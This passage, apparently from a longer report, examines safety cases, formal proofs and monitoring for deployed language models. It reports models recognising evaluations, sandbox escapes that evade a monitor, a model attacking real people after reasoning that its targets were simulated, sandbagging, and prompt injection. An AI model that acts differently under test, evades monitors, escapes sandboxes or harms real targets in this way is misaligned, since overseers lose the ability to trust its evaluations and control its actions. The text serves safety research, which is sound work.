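Even a very low probability is little protection against an attacker. Wu and Hilton suggest a way to address this for models that behave well only during testing. The auditor would choose a distribution wide enough to include every input the model could meet in use, and define B so strictly that the model could never produce it by accident. Any probability above zero would then be a warning. But the estimator would have to distinguish extremely small probabilities from zero. A 50-bit trigger like the one in the section on hardness has a probability of about one in 10^15, a million times smaller than that of the rarest outputs in these tests.

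## What a safety argument for a deployed language model needs

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and kept its rating of the model's misalignment risk at "low". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog review of the model's documentation, tentatively agrees with the rating but calls Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds "a function of vibes". Assessors of deployed language models also already have to deal with models that may recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5.2 before release. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

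A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has a separate measure that comes closer to showing whether the model acts on it. Anthropic audits the model's behaviour automatically, and an investigator then examines each transcript with interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activations. A judge model scores the result from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

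Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the test. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model misbehaves in one out of ten cases that it doesn't recognise as tests. The auditor then runs 100 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the model recognised none of them, a bad model had a 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, chance of passing, and the auditor's estimate drops to roughly one in 700,000. If the model recognised 96 of them, only the other four count. A bad model would pass those four 66% of the time, so the estimate drops only to 3.3%.

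A proof keeps its value even if the model can recognise tests, because it covers every input in the domain. Interpretability readings of audit transcripts lack this advantage, because they are observations of a model that may have recognised the audit.

Monitoring a model in use is another way to avoid relying on tests. Developers typically have one AI agent read another's actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one experiment, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded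 without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

### What a safety case contains

The standard way to combine such evidence in other dangerous industries is a safety case, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes this definition and traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and builders of high-rises have since adopted them.

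The refusal filter from the first section would need only a short safety argument. The claim is that the filter refuses every request that names a dangerous substance and asks for instructions. The argument is that these two features are a sufficient reason for refusal, and the evidence is the table of all the filter's possible inputs. The conditions are that the deployed filter is the one in the table and that another program correctly extracts the features from the text. The last condition is easy to overlook. If that program doesn't recognise a nickname for the substance, the filter may not refuse the request, even though the proof about the filter is correct.

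*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence for AI safety cases into seven families, including mechanistic evidence and formal methods. A proved sufficient reason about neurons would belong to both. The paper also explains that the traditional approach, used in aviation and nuclear engineering, fits modern AI poorly because it relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing.

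### What the 2026 risk assessments rest on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure as a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities | unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | low |
| Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive | very unlikely |
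| Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts | low |
| Mitigating catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | likely |
| Mitigating catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | somewhat likely |
| The list of threats considered | sufficient |
| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | low |

All eight are judgements of likelihood or adequacy, not formal guarantees about the model's internals. Taylor and colleagues similarly say that developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended.

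Much of the case depends on the first claim. Covert capabilities are a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If the model can't hide misbehaviour, finding none is good evidence that it rarely misbehaves. Other evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained misaligned models, and the alignment tests themselves.

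The fifth claim relies partly on Anthropic's argument that a model trying to cause harm would probably try many times and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being caught, 50 attempts would all go unnoticed only 0.5% of the time. But if the model finds one method that always fools the monitor, it can use that method 50 times without being caught. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its case, that covert capabilities may be stronger and evaluation awareness more common than it believes.

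Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the company had raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The card puts its analyses of the model's internals in the part on how reliable the alignment assessment is, so interpretability serves as a check on the behavioural evidence, as in the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2. The card also reports that monitoring found no long-term strategic deception by Mythos 5.1, but this is less reassuring because the model ranks among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected.

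Outside reviewers also assess Anthropic's cases. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August case for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. Such reviewers have to accept many of the developer's observations without verifying them. They could check a formal certificate by running a program, but they would need access to the model's weights.

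### Defining the harm

A proof can replace one of these judgements only if "not B" can be written as a mathematical condition. Some conditions are easy to write, such as "the agent never deletes a file outside its workspace". Anthropic's report also covers much harder cases, such as diffuse sandbagging, in which a model puts less than its full effort into safety research. A verifier can't test for sandbagging by checking the answer alone, because a mediocre answer looks the same whether the model held back or could do no better. The definition has to compare what the model did with what it could have done.

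An auditor could instead train a classifier to recognise harmful replies, then prove that the model never produces a reply the classifier flags. But the classifier's mistakes would limit what the proof shows. If the classifier can't decode some cipher, a model that gives weapon instructions only in that cipher still satisfies the proved condition.

### Covering real prompts and tool outputs

A language model receives all its input as tokens, including web pages, files and the results of programs it runs. "Every token string up to the length limit" is therefore a precise domain that covers every possible input. But the safety claim is probably false over that domain, because a single string that produces B, even a meaningless one, would refute it.

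A narrower domain could make the claim true, but someone has to describe it and keep other inputs out. This is especially hard for agents, because anyone can write a web page that an agent might read. Attackers hide instructions in such pages, a technique called indirect prompt injection. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of these attacks. The benchmark measures robustness to the attacks it contains, but it doesn't define a set of inputs on which the model is safe.

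Developers can enforce a domain when inputs have a fixed format, for example when a tool can return only one of twelve status codes. The verified quotation circuit had such a domain, with 1,280 fixed prompts. Few of the requests that worry a safety auditor are this predictable.

### Long outputs

A guarantee about the next token doesn't automatically extend to a whole reply, because random sampling gives every token some chance. If an unsafe token's logit is 10 below the safe token's, the odds against it are about 22,000 to 1. If the same choice comes up at each of 1,000 positions, the unsafe token appears in about 4.4% of replies. A proof that the safe token has the highest logit is therefore enough only if the developer always selects the top token or blocks the unsafe one.

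Blocking tokens also works only when particular tokens are harmful in themselves, and instructions for making a weapon consist mostly of ordinary words. The auditor therefore needs a condition on the whole reply, and the proof must show that if the condition holds for a partial reply, it still holds after the next token. For an agent, the proof must also cover whatever its tools return.

### Fixed weights and exact arithmetic

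A proof covers one set of weights. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 came out about ten weeks apart. At that pace, a proof that took a year to write would describe a model its developer had already replaced several times. A proof about weights may also leave out part of the deployed system. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a claim that relies on Fable's safeguards doesn't apply to Mythos.

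Computers also round their results, so the order of operations matters. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The hardware that runs a language model may add numbers in a different order depending on how it groups users' requests, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits. The margin rule from earlier can allow for this. If rounding changes each logit by at most 0.01, a proved gap of more than 0.02 stays positive. But someone has to prove the 0.01 limit for the hardware and software that run the deployed model.

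### Modelling the outside world

Some outputs are harmful only in certain settings. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. The model attempted a supply-chain attack, which spreads through software that other people rely on, against real people unconnected to the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model frequently used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

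The same commands would have harmed nobody if the targets really had been simulated. A condition on the model's output can't distinguish real targets from simulated ones. An auditor can either forbid the commands everywhere, which would also prevent legitimate security tests, or add a description of the world to the proof.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes such a description central to its framework. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

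The approach is at its most convincing when the proof doesn't need to explain the neural network at all. Suppose an agent controls a water tank that holds 100 litres and currently contains 60. It proposes to add 5 litres a minute for 6 minutes. The world model assumes that the valve may let through up to 20% too much, so the tank could end up with

60 + 5 × 1.2 × 6 = 96 litres.

The checker approves the plan. It would reject a plan to fill for 7 minutes, because the tank could then reach 102 litres. These answers are correct even if the agent is deceptive or knows that someone is testing it. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which grew out of the same ideas, calls this kind of checker a gatekeeper. Supporters can add that testing alone can't establish the tiny failure rates people expect of a nuclear plant. They also expect AI to do much of the modelling and proof-writing, since a small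 program can check the result.

Sceptics doubt that the world model will be good enough. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about a mathematical description, so its guarantee holds in the physical world only as far as that description is accurate. In the tank example, the gauge might be stuck at 60, or someone might have opened a second tap. Engineers can inspect a tank, but nobody has equations as good as those for a tank to describe how an infection spreads through a city or how people respond to a persuasive argument, and many of the worst scenarios involve biology or human decisions.

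A more cautious world model could answer part of this objection, for instance by requiring two gauges and closing the valve when they disagree. But it couldn't protect against a hazard that nobody thought to include. Anthropic's seventh claim, that its list of threats is sufficient, has the same weakness, and a proof about the listed threats wouldn't fix it. The framework therefore looks strong for machinery with few inputs and well-understood physics, such as the aircraft advice system in the section on solver experiments, but much weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

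### Interpretability as one layer of evidence

Other researchers don't expect a guarantee from any single method. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to be highly reliable alone, but that interpretability is still worth having as one of several layers of defence. On this view, interpretability should be judged against the evidence a developer would have without it. For example, readings of a model's internals might reveal that it treated an audit as a test even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. A developer could use that evidence without proving that any circuit is sufficient for the model's behaviour.

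The layers add less if they fail together, as the two filters in the previous section did on requests in Welsh. Behavioural tests and readings taken during those tests could easily fail together, because both may miss a problem in a model that detects the test. A proof fails for other reasons, such as a bad definition of harm or a domain that leaves out real inputs. So even a narrow proof can add something that more testing wouldn't, as long as it covers a property that matters.

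### A claim that a formal explanation could support today

One way to make a narrow proof useful is to fix only facts that the language model can't influence and let everything else vary. Suppose an agent's tool calls have to pass through a gate, a small neural network that can block them. The gate has four inputs:

- w is 1 if the call writes anything outside the agent's workspace, and 0 otherwise.
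- a is 1 if a person has approved the call, and 0 otherwise.
- r is a risk score from 0 to 1, which a monitor computes from the language model's activations.
- t is the language model's own rating, from 0 to 1, of how safe the call is.

The gate has two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(3w − 3a + r)

h2 = ReLU(t − w)

It blocks the call if h1 − 2·h2 is above zero.

For an outside write without approval, w = 1 and a = 0. Then h1 = 3 + r and h2 = 0, so the score is at least 3 for any r and t. Together, w = 1 and a = 0 are a sufficient reason for blocking, but neither is enough alone. If a person approves the write and r = 0, the score is 0 and the call goes through. If the call stays inside the workspace with r = 0 and t = 1, the score is −2 and the call also goes through.

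The explanation can also be stated in terms of the neurons. h2 is at most 1 on every input in the domain, so whenever h1 is at least 3, the score is at least 1 and the gate blocks the call. Patching h2 with any value it can take therefore wouldn't unblock an unapproved outside write.

The safety claim is that no tool call that writes outside the workspace will run without a person's approval. It holds under these conditions:

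1. Ordinary code sets w, and it recognises every kind of outside write, including sending a message or publishing software.
2. The language model can't set a or forge an approval.
3. Ordinary code keeps r and t between 0 and 1. If t could reach 3, an unapproved outside write with r = 0 would score 3 − 4 = −1 and go through.
4. Every tool call passes through the gate, and a blocked call doesn't run.
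5. The gate in use has the verified weights, and rounding changes its score by less than 3.
6. Someone checks the claim again after any change to the gate, the tools or their permissions.

Engineers can inspect all of this without knowing anything about the language model's intentions. The claim doesn't cover harmful writes inside the workspace, calls that a person approves by mistake, or deliberately poor research.

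A one-line rule, "block if w = 1 and a = 0", would give the same guarantee and be easier to verify. A neural gate is worth using only if its other decisions, such as which calls inside the workspace look suspicious, need learned judgement. The proof then establishes that the gate still follows the rule after training. A realistic gate would have far more than two neurons. The solver experiments have proved sufficient reasons in much larger networks, but only for neighbourhoods of individual images.
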